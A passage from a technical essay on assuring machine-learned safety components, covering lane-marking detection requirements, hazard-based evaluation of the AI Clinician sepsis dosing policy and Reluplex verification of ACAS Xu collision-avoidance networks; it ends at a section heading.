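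A conventional requirement might be that the network shall report the positions of the lane markings to the tracker whenever the markings are visible. No network does this every time, and the requirement doesn't specify how often the network may fail or how precise the positions must be. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a more detailed template. The writer fills in the context and condition in which the requirement applies, a metric such as sideways error, and an acceptance criterion such as "below 0.66 metres". The writer also specifies the number of images over which to judge the metric, the permitted probability of failure, and the confidence with which the requirement must hold. The number of images is the most useful addition, because a long run of missed markings can cause harm even though a single miss doesn't.

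### From a run of frames to a percentage

The requirements for the model use standard measures. A true positive is a marking that the network detects, and a false negative is one it misses. A false positive is a reported marking that isn't there, and a true negative is a correct report that there is no marking. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Recall is the share of real markings that the network detects, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

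Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate two intermediate limits. At most 0.798 of the frames may have no detected marking, whether because the network missed it or because there was none, and at most 0.027 of the frames may be wrong. The paper shows little of the working, so the two calculations below are reconstructions, but they reproduce both numbers. Each starts from the paper's limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a whole run of bad frames.

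For the first limit, suppose that each frame lacks a detected marking with probability q, independently of the others. The probability of 94 such frames in a row is then q⁹⁴, and

q⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives q = 0.798.

For the second, the paper assumes that errors become more likely as a run continues, by a factor of 1.05 per frame. If the first frame is wrong with probability p, the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row is

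p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³,

and setting this equal to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives p = 0.027.

In the second calculation, the factor for a single frame can't be a probability, because with p = 0.027 it passes 1 after about 75 frames and reaches about 28 for the last one. If we cap each factor at 1, p can be as high as 0.24, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.76. The mistake therefore makes the requirement stricter than the paper's model justifies.

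This result is not reassuring, because it depends almost entirely on the assumed growth of 5% per frame, for which the paper gives no data. If instead a wrong frame is followed by another wrong frame 99% of the time, a run of 143 wrong frames is about a quarter as likely as a single error that could start it, and p must be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The two assumptions give limits that differ by a factor of about a hundred million.

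The units are also inconsistent. The limits for the car and for perception are per hour, but the calculations apply 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a single run. An hour at 100 frames per second contains more than 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each had a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 150 times the limit for the whole car. If the frames are independent, lowering q from 0.798 to about 0.71 would fix this by bringing the probability of a 94-frame run down to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a full hour. Such a small change is enough only because the probability of a run, q⁹⁴, falls very steeply as q falls, and it falls that steeply only if the frames are independent.

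### Frames that fail together

Consecutive frames on a road are far from independent. If the paint is worn and the sun is low, the network sees nearly the same difficult image a hundred times a second, and whatever made it miss the marking in one frame is still there in the next. Compare two imaginary networks over an hour of driving, or 360,000 frames:

- One network is wrong in every eighth frame. Its accuracy is 0.875, so it fails the requirement, but it never makes two errors in a row.
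- The other is perfect except for one stretch of worn markings in low sun, where it finds nothing for two seconds. It is wrong in 200 frames and has an accuracy of 0.9994. It also has 200 consecutive frames without a detection, more than twice as many as the component may have.

The first network would probably cause the tracker few problems. The second easily meets the accuracy requirement but breaks the limit on consecutive frames once an hour, while the failure budget for perception allows only a few failures per billion hours. Not every such stretch would take the car out of its lane, since the road may be straight, but accuracy still ranks the two networks in the wrong order.

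Shahbeigi and colleagues accept part of this. They write that systematic failures, which specific inputs or gaps in the data can trigger, may persist with certainty until they are fixed. Probabilistic guarantees alone can't deal with such failures, so developers must eliminate them and go through the safety process again after any reproducible failure found in validation. But this leaves the failures most likely to cause a lane departure out of the calculation. Developers can eliminate a blind spot only after finding it, and they can't eliminate conditions such as low sun that can trigger failures.

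The same difficulty arises in an aviation example from *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), in which a network looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The system may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system takes 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, independently, the probability of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well below the limit. Pai therefore requires a recall of at least 0.9. But if the network always detects the sign in either all 12 images or none, the same 10% miss rate means that the system misses the sign in 10% of operations, 500 times the permitted rate.

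Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them. Pai is right about verification. However, the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements only if the team also tests the requirement for the whole taxi operation on real image sequences, because meeting the recall figure does not guarantee that the operation meets its requirement.

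Simulation results also suggest that the length of a failure matters more than average performance. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. How long the gaps between detections lasted had a much stronger effect. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends that, without strong arguments to the contrary, engineers cautiously assume that errors in measured distance make each other more likely when they are close together in time.

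The safety case can also state the step from frames to sequences explicitly, as *The missing link* (2021) does with a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence using the probabilities of errors in individual frames. The formula can differ between operating conditions. Such an expression would have given Shahbeigi and colleagues a place to justify the factor of 1.05, or to replace it with separate values for fresh and worn paint.

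### Thresholds that do not match the derivation

The limit of 0.027 on the share of wrong frames corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the paper requires only 0.889. This raises the permitted share of errors from 2.7% to 11.1%, about fourfold. The paper reports balancing the stricter figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but it doesn't identify the mitigations or give the results, so an assessor can't follow the reasoning. With the relaxed value, the uncapped formula gives a "probability" of more than 10⁷⁸.

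Even with the limits on recall and precision, the requirements are looser than the 0.027 from which those limits were derived. Take 1,000 frames, of which 990 contain a marking. A network that finds 902 of these markings and wrongly reports one in four of the remaining ten frames has an accuracy of 0.908, a recall of 0.911 and a precision of 0.996. It meets all three requirements with 92 wrong frames, whereas the 0.027 would allow 27.

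All these measures also count every error of the same kind equally. A false marking can be closer to the car than the real one or further away, and Shahbeigi and colleagues themselves consider the closer one more dangerous. In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins write more generally that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation, because the consequences of an error depend on the situation.

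The last requirement for the model, on the position of detected markings, is wrong as written. It requires a mean squared error below 0.66 metres, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. The intended limit may be 0.66², or about 0.44 square metres, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.66 metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres would allow a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the tolerance the requirement is meant to enforce.

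Even with the right unit, an average does not bound any single error. If the average covers a whole dataset, one detection in 100 can be 6.5 metres off, nearly two lanes, when the other 99 are perfect. Over an hour of driving, a run of 150 frames with an error of 2 metres adds less than 0.002 square metres to the mean. If the average covers only the left and right markings in one image, one can be 0.9 metres off when the other is exact. A limit on the largest error in any run of 143 frames would follow more directly from the perception requirement.

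The case study has no dataset, trained network or test results, so nobody can yet check how much these gaps matter in practice. The lane-centring chain does explain the source of its targets more fully than SMIRK's does. Shahbeigi and colleagues announced follow-up papers covering the full derivations, the template's confidence slot and the data requirements, but no follow-up with data or test results seems to have appeared by October 2026.

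### Dividing the operating conditions

All the figures for the model apply to one partial operational domain (POD), a subset of the operational design domain covering particular conditions, such as a highway in sunshine. A tree organises the domain's attributes, with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. Starting from the first POD, called POD₀, the team repeatedly changes an attribute that affects the network, for example from sun to rain, and merges the resulting POD with the earlier ones until they cover every condition that matters to the network. Road surface belongs in the tree, but air temperature may not. The team records the attributes it leaves out so that an assessor can compare the PODs with the full domain.

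Each set of performance requirements lists the PODs in which it must hold. In AMLAS, performance and robustness are separate kinds of requirement, and SMIRK's robustness requirements had no numbers. Here, robustness means meeting the same numbers in every listed POD. If someone had defined a POD for worn markings in low sun, a network that couldn't detect those markings would fail in that POD, however good its average was.

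The number of PODs is the main obstacle. A network may cope with worn paint or low sun alone but not with both together, so changing one attribute at a time is not enough. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 things that can degrade the images from a single camera, such as a scratched lens, vibration or low light, and sorts them into five groups. Excluding impossible combinations, the groups contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. Each situation combines factors from only one group, so none includes both a scratched lens and low light. Combining all five groups would produce about 81 million situations, not counting road features such as bends. The paper leaves the choice of the most critical PODs to future work.

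The case study also doesn't divide the failure budget of 10⁻⁸ per hour among the PODs. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, provide a way to do this. They divide the operating domain into situations, estimate a component's failure probability in each, and weight each estimate by how often the situation occurs. If worn markings in low sun make up 0.1% of driving time, for example, the car could fail in those conditions at 10⁻⁵ per hour and still meet the overall limit, but only if it never failed anywhere else.

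CUBICS also calculates an uncertainty for each situation as W/(r + W), where r is the number of observations of that situation and W is usually 2 for a result that is either safe or unsafe. The uncertainty is 1 without observations and 0.02 after 98. Thousands of hours in good weather therefore do not reduce the uncertainty for low sun. However, Herd and colleagues still treat the trials within a situation as interchangeable, with a roughly constant failure probability. If the situations are too broad, the frames in them will again fail together, and counting each frame as an observation would make the uncertainty fall much too fast.

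### How much driving would confirm the top figure?

A more direct approach is to skip the chain, drive the car and count lane departures. Suppose the car fails with probability p in each hour, independently of other hours. The probability of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, we need a test that a car with rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

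e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 3 × 10⁸ hours of testing without a lane departure. One car driving day and night would need about 34,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 34. A single departure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same rule for kilometres driven. The test driving must also represent normal use, and if the team retrains the network, the old hours count only as far as the new version resembles the old one.

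Labelling the images makes direct testing even less practical. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated what it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than human drivers, using fatal accidents in Germany as the reference. Even under their most favourable assumptions, the test would need 1.5 trillion labelled frames, at a cost of 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. They acknowledge that several of the inputs are rough guesses, but no plausible correction would make the test affordable.

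Prior evidence can replace some of the driving, and a Bayesian calculation shows how much. Suppose the engineers' initial belief about the failure rate λ follows the exponential density b·exp(−bλ). After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/(b + n), so the prior counts as b hours of failure-free driving. If the team wants to drive only a million hours, its prior must count as the other 299 million. Simulation and experience with earlier versions might justify a large b, but then the safety case depends mainly on the argument for b and very little on the million hours of driving.

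Redundancy could reduce the testing required, but only if the systems fail almost independently. With two independent perception systems that each fail in one hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁸. Using the correction that Gottschalk and colleagues apply for testing two systems, each would need only about 37,000 failure-free hours. But they measured the correlation between the errors of separately trained networks on small image datasets, including handwritten characters, and found values close to 0.60 even for the most different networks. If the two lane detectors had that correlation, they would fail together at about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 6,000 times the target. Small images represent roads poorly, so the exact value may not carry over. However, the correlation would have to be around 0.0001 or lower to keep joint failures near the target, and confirming that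 directly means watching for joint failures at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is the original problem. Using different kinds of sensor reduced the correlation in their experiments, but not enough to achieve the full reduction in testing.

Testing individual components saves the most time where engineers can create a condition instead of waiting for it. They can feed the tracker 94 blank frames on a thousand different bends and check whether the car stays in its lane. They can also estimate what share of perception errors could cause the vehicle to fail. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) puts this share at only 19.9% of severe errors in highway driving, assuming that missed objects do not depend on speed. If a similar share applied to lane centring, the team could allow about five times as many severe perception errors, and the 3 × 10⁸ hours would fall to 6 × 10⁷.

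The percentages for the model are much easier to test. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate the sign detector's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger deviation. A camera at 100 frames per second records that many in less than five minutes, but the images would have to come from thousands of different places and times to be close to independent. Such a test could confirm a recall of 0.910, but it would not measure how often a car meets 30 metres of road on which the network finds no markings, which is needed for the lane-centring argument in every condition in which the car will drive.

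## Sepsis treatment: testing a learned dosing policy against named clinical hazards

The lane-centring study derives its targets carefully but has no data to test them on. The AI Clinician, a system that recommends drug doses in intensive care, had plenty of data, but its developers had not yet defined which recommendations would be hazardous.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, while too much can cause fluid build-up, bleeding or stroke. The traditional target is a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mmHg, although *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports growing doubt that one target suits every patient.

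### What the policy takes in and recommends

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning assigns numerical rewards to what follows each action, and the trained policy picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. The AI Clinician's reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died. The researchers trained the policy entirely on hospital records, without experimenting on patients.

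The training data cover 17,083 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions in Boston. The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For each block, the system uses 48 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to assign the patient to one of 750 states. It then recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, according to *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024). *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that the states are memoryless, so two patients in the same state get the same recommendation however they reached it. A doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation.

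### Four hazards as conditions on a patient and a dose

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to this policy in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team included developers of the AI Clinician and safety researchers from York. Because experts disagree on the right dose in sepsis and no simulator is good enough to find the limits safely, the team named four decisions that are probably dangerous instead of trying to define correct treatment. These decisions were based on expert opinion and the medical literature, and they cover too little and too much of each drug.

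The table lists each hazard as a patient state and a dose, and shows how often it occurred in 984,269 recorded decision points. Central venous pressure (CVP), measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Patient's state | Hazardous dose | Times the state occurred | Hazardous decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low pressure | Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7% ± 0.6) |
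| B. Too much vasopressor | Mean pressure above 95 mmHg | Top vasopressor level, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5% ± 0.1) |
| C. Fluids withheld | Mean pressure at most 55 mmHg and CVP at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.9% ± 3.8) |
| D. Too much fluid | Mean pressure at least 75 mmHg, CVP at least 15 mmHg and more than 10 L of accumulated fluid | Top fluid level, above 240 mL per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4% ± 1.0) |

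The paper does not report margins of error for these rates. The 95% margins in the table are calculated from the counts, assuming every decision is independent.

Hazard A becomes this test:

IF mean pressure < 55 AND vasopressor dose = 0 AND fluid rate ≤ 20 mL/hour, THEN count one hazardous decision.

Consider an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman with pneumonia, in four versions:

| Invented case | Mean pressure | Vasopressor | Fluid per hour | Result for hazard A |
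|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 mmHg | none | 10 mL | hazardous |
| 2 | 52 mmHg | none | 30 mL | not counted |
| 3 | 52 mmHg | lowest dose | 10 mL | not counted |
| 4 | 58 mmHg | none | 10 mL | not counted |

In case 2 the patient gets two tablespoons of fluid an hour, which is hardly treatment. In case 4 her blood pressure is still well below the traditional target. Because there is no accepted cut-off, Festor and colleagues repeated their comparisons over a range of blood pressure limits, which partly deals with case 4. The test also looks at each decision point separately, so a patient's first untreated block counts as much as her fifth, even though sustained low pressure is what damages organs.

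### How often the policy met the conditions

The same test works on the policy. For each recorded decision point, the team looked up what the policy would have recommended and checked that dose against the patient's actual state. For each hazard, it then compared the policy's rate with the clinicians' using

z = (p_AI − p_human) / √(2p(1 − p)/N),

where N is the number of decision points in the hazardous state and p is the average of the two rates. A value of z beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The policy had a significantly lower rate for A, B and D, and the difference for C was not significant.

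This formula assumes independent decisions, which is as doubtful here as it was for consecutive camera frames. A patient with low blood pressure in one block often still has it in the next, and if the records come from the original 17,083 patients, each patient supplies about 58 decision points on average. If the 661 situations for hazard C came in runs of ten with the same treatment, they would carry about as much information as 66 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 3.8 to about 12 percentage points. The formula also treats the clinicians' and the policy's decisions as separate samples although they are for the same patients, which could make the test too cautious. Resampling whole patients would have handled both problems.

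Over all four hazards, the totals were:

| | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.9% |

(The clinicians' counts for the separate hazards add up to exactly 1,000 more than their total. Some decisions meet two conditions, but A and C can share at most 356, so a misprint is possible.)

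### From the hazards to the reward

The retrained policy in the last row is the most original part of the study. Festor and colleagues went back to the training records and subtracted 30 points from the reward for every clinician's decision that met one of the four conditions. Leaving aside any discounting of later rewards, the training objective became

total reward = reward for survival − 30 × (number of hazardous decisions).

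They chose a penalty of 30 by trial and error, to make it large enough to change the policy. They then retrained the policy with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state from recorded sequences. An assessor can now trace hazard A to a written condition, then to a term in the training objective and to a test result. SMIRK's hazards influenced its training only indirectly, through the choice of images and of the best model version.

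The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians, compared with 6.6% fewer for the original, a modest gain for a penalty aimed directly at those decisions. The paper shows the policy's rates for the separate hazards only in charts, but a minimum for hazard A can be worked out from its text. The retrained policy's rate was no higher than the clinicians' for any hazard, so B, C and D together account for at most 6,859 of its 18,929 hazardous recommendations, the clinicians' count for those three. Hazard A therefore accounts for at least 12,070. If the totals use the limits in the table, the retrained policy still recommended little or no treatment in at least 41% of the situations with a mean pressure below 55.

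A likely reason is that the policy chooses one dose for everyone in each of the 750 states, while the hazard depends on the patient's exact blood pressure. Suppose clinicians gave no treatment 1,000 times in some state, and the pressure was below 55 in 50 of those cases. The average penalty for "no treatment" in that state is then 30 × 50/1,000 = 1.5 points, which a small difference in survival can outweigh. A rule that checked the policy's chosen dose against the patient's own pressure would catch all 50 cases.

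*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician*, the developers' 2019 reply to earlier critics, describes another protection, which limits the policy to doses that clinicians gave relatively often. This limit keeps out bizarre recommendations, but it is unlikely to remove hazard A, because clinicians left pressures below 55 untreated more than half the time.

The 2026 paper *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* instead trains with a separate safety constraint that limits blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, to 8.5 mmol/L. Lactate reflects harm more directly than a list of forbidden doses does, but this limit is high. *ABC'S of AI*, a critique of another sepsis study, suggests that 2 mmol/L is a sensible point to consider adding another vasopressor.

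### Did the policy become safer?

The 12% comes from the training records, so the team scored the retrained policy on the same patients and the same four conditions that had shaped its reward. SMIRK's verification images, by contrast, included people who were not in its training data. A policy that copied the clinicians but changed each hazardous dose just enough that it no longer counted as hazardous would score zero on all four hazards, but that score alone would not show that the policy was safe.

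The retrained policy did move somewhat in this direction. It recommended more low-dose vasopressors, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a possible attempt to correct untreated low pressure. That may be right, but the lowest dose is also the smallest change that avoids the penalty for A, as in case 3, and a token dose lowers the count as much as adequate treatment does. A useful check would be whether a hazard that carried no penalty also became rarer.

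Many other hazards could be added to the four conditions tested. Festor and colleagues mention giving rapid infusions to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) points out that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can disturb the heart's rhythm, and that a policy based only on the current state may produce many of them. The four conditions can't detect these changes because none includes the previous dose. The University of York's project page, *Safety of the AI clinician*, mentions five unsafe scenarios without listing them, while the published study has four. Festor and colleagues reply to this objection that the method is iterative and new hazards can be added. That is true, but the 12% figure applies only to the current four.

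The comparison with clinicians is also biased, because it can count a clinician's sensible decision as hazardous and credit the policy for disagreeing, even when the policy lacks the reason for the decision. In a separate analysis, the team found that doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with low lactate and less organ failure. They may have chosen not to treat it because those patients were otherwise fairly well. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and some dying patients probably remained in the data despite the team's efforts to exclude them. Incomplete records can also lead to poor recommendations from the policy. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes how a system that lacks part of the fluid record might recommend more fluid for a patient whom a doctor can see already has too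 much.

A deeper problem is that the team tested the policy on patient states produced by the clinicians' earlier doses. If the policy had treated these patients from the start, they would have reached different states. A policy that gives less fluid might rarely bring a patient to the 10 litres in hazard D, but might bring more patients to the low blood pressure in hazard A. The study therefore measures how often the policy errs in situations that clinicians created, not how often it would create a hazard itself.

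Festor and colleagues counted hazardous recommendations but did not assess what happened to patients after such decisions, so the counts don't measure harm. They also estimated each policy's value by off-policy evaluation, which uses records of clinicians' decisions to predict how patients would fare under a new policy. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0. The researchers interpret this as a sign that making the policy safer reduced performance only slightly, but acknowledge that the retrained policy's score includes the new penalties. The 9.5-point drop could therefore come entirely from the penalties or partly from worse predicted survival. Scoring both policies with the original reward would separate the two.

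Even then, the survival reward has a weakness. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, warn that labels in such data count death as failure and bias models towards more aggressive treatment, although for some patients sepsis is the natural end of life. Martin-Loeches and Zhang (2026), in *Precision medicine in sepsis*, add that models trained on prescriptions may confuse a treatment's effect with the reason for giving it. For example, if doctors reserve high doses for the sickest patients, the doses will appear to cause deaths. Martin-Loeches and Zhang conclude that treatment recommendations need causal evaluation.

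### Tests with doctors

An overall score calculated from patient records can hide worse results for some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a different sepsis system on 6,928 patients who were not in its training data. Overall, the system's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than that of the clinicians' decisions (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it was 2.98 points lower, although the interval included zero (−6.24 to 1.38). The difference between these patients and the rest was significant.

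They then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases, for which five experts had rated every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Physicians who saw the system's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have lowered the rate to 31.8%, but these physicians mostly adjusted poor advice instead of accepting or ignoring it. Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid. When that list wrongly included good treatments, these physicians chose the listed treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without advice. A count of hazardous doses would not include this effect, because the system had not recommended a dose.

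*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI Clinician's own team, tested whether doctors would stop unsafe recommendations. It put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a member of the research team as the nurse. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and gave each doctor six, two of which were unsafe. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if we include those where they asked a senior colleague. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

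In the ward experiment, a third of the advice was unsafe, whereas the retrained policy met a hazard condition at only 1.9% of decision points. If doctors reacted the same way at that rate, then in every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 16 of the 19 hazardous ones and about 285 of the other 981. That many unnecessary interruptions might well make doctors less attentive, so the 83% stop rate for unsafe advice is probably optimistic for daily use.

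A trial on hospital wards could replace some of these assumptions. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in two British hospital trusts, at first in "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the treating doctors. Shadow mode would show how often the system makes hazardous recommendations with current patients and live data, although clinicians' doses would still determine each patient's next state. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. A follow-up, *AI Clinician XP2*, was due to finish in June 2023 with about 64 participants, but in June 2026 its registry entry listed its status as unknown and had not changed since February 2023.

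## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties over whole regions of input

Festor and colleagues wrote each hazard in sepsis treatment as a condition on a few numbers, but they could only count how often the policy met it in recorded cases. For a small network with few inputs, engineers can sometimes prove that a condition holds for every input in a range, including inputs never recorded or tested. A standard test case for such proofs is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

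### Five numbers in, one advisory out

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 GB (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*), which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks that imitate the table and together take up less than 3 MB. These networks are an early prototype, not the standardised system.

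The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. The system has seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
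| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | Nine values from 0 to 100 s |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | Five advisories |

The last two inputs select one of the 9 × 5 = 45 networks, which takes the other five as its inputs. Each network has 300 internal units in six layers and scores each of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

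The hazard is a near mid-air collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) define it as a horizontal distance below 500 feet when τ is zero, so it is also a condition on the inputs. The operational design domain is equally simple, a set of predefined input ranges (Pagetti, 2023). Pagetti (2022) called ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for certifying a learned component, because the networks replace a table that already contains the right answers, whereas no such table exists for a pedestrian detector.

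### Proving a bound by hand

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. It reads:

IF 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, THEN "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

This region is about one part in 40 million of the whole input range, so 1.5 million random test inputs would probably miss it. But it contains far too many inputs to test one by one.

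A proof works with ranges instead of single inputs. Take the toy braking network again, with h₁ = max(0, 20 − d), h₂ = max(0, v) and s = h₁ + 2h₂ − 15, where the car brakes if s > 0. Suppose the object is 0 to 10 metres away and approaches at 3 to 10 metres per second. Then

- h₁ lies between 10 and 20,
- h₂ lies between 3 and 10, and
- s lies between 10 + 6 − 15 = 1 and 20 + 20 − 15 = 25.

The score is always positive, so the network brakes for every object in this range. If we extend the range to all approaching objects closer than 20 metres, the same calculation gives only the bounds −15 and 25 for s. Because s could be negative or positive within these bounds, they neither prove nor disprove the property. It is false here, because the network doesn't brake for the object at 18 metres.

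Ranges can also be too loose to prove a property that is true. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input x and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

We want to prove that y is at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that y is at most 2. The calculation ignores the fact that both units can't be positive at once. Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

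- If x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = −x, which is at most 1.

Together the cases cover every x in the range, so the bound is proved. (The paper describes the output of this network as always identical to the input, but its equations give that result only when x is not negative.)

### What Reluplex does with 300 units

The function max(0, x) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When x is positive, the unit is active and returns x. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. It is linear in either state, and the simplex algorithm can solve linear equations and inequalities efficiently. However, trying every combination of unit states in an ACAS Xu network would mean checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

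Reluplex postpones the splitting. It searches for a violation, meaning an input within the stated region for which the network gives the forbidden output. Each unit has one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after it, and during the search the two may temporarily disagree. For the network above, suppose the solver must find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1:

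1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too small, the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The outputs of the two units must add up to y, so it raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has an output of 0.5 but an input of 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. The solver raises the unit's input to 0.5.
4. That input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit then has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, as it should.

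Every constraint now holds, and the solver has found x = 0.5 without splitting anything. It splits a unit into its two states only after repairing it five times. Meanwhile, it keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often shows that only one of a unit's states is possible. Katz and colleagues report that splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no violation exists, so the property holds for the whole region.

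They first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. The best of the five solved three queries, while Reluplex solved all eight and never needed more than 93 seconds. They then checked ten properties, each on the networks for which it was meant:

| Property | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
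| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
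| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 36 | 5 |

The runs that produced an answer took about ten days of computing time in total. The solver ran out of time on Property 7, the only property that covers the full range of all five inputs.

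The violations are as useful as the proofs. For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. That may be reasonable, but it means the written property was not really a requirement. A safety case would have to record who changed it and why.

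### From one advisory to a whole encounter

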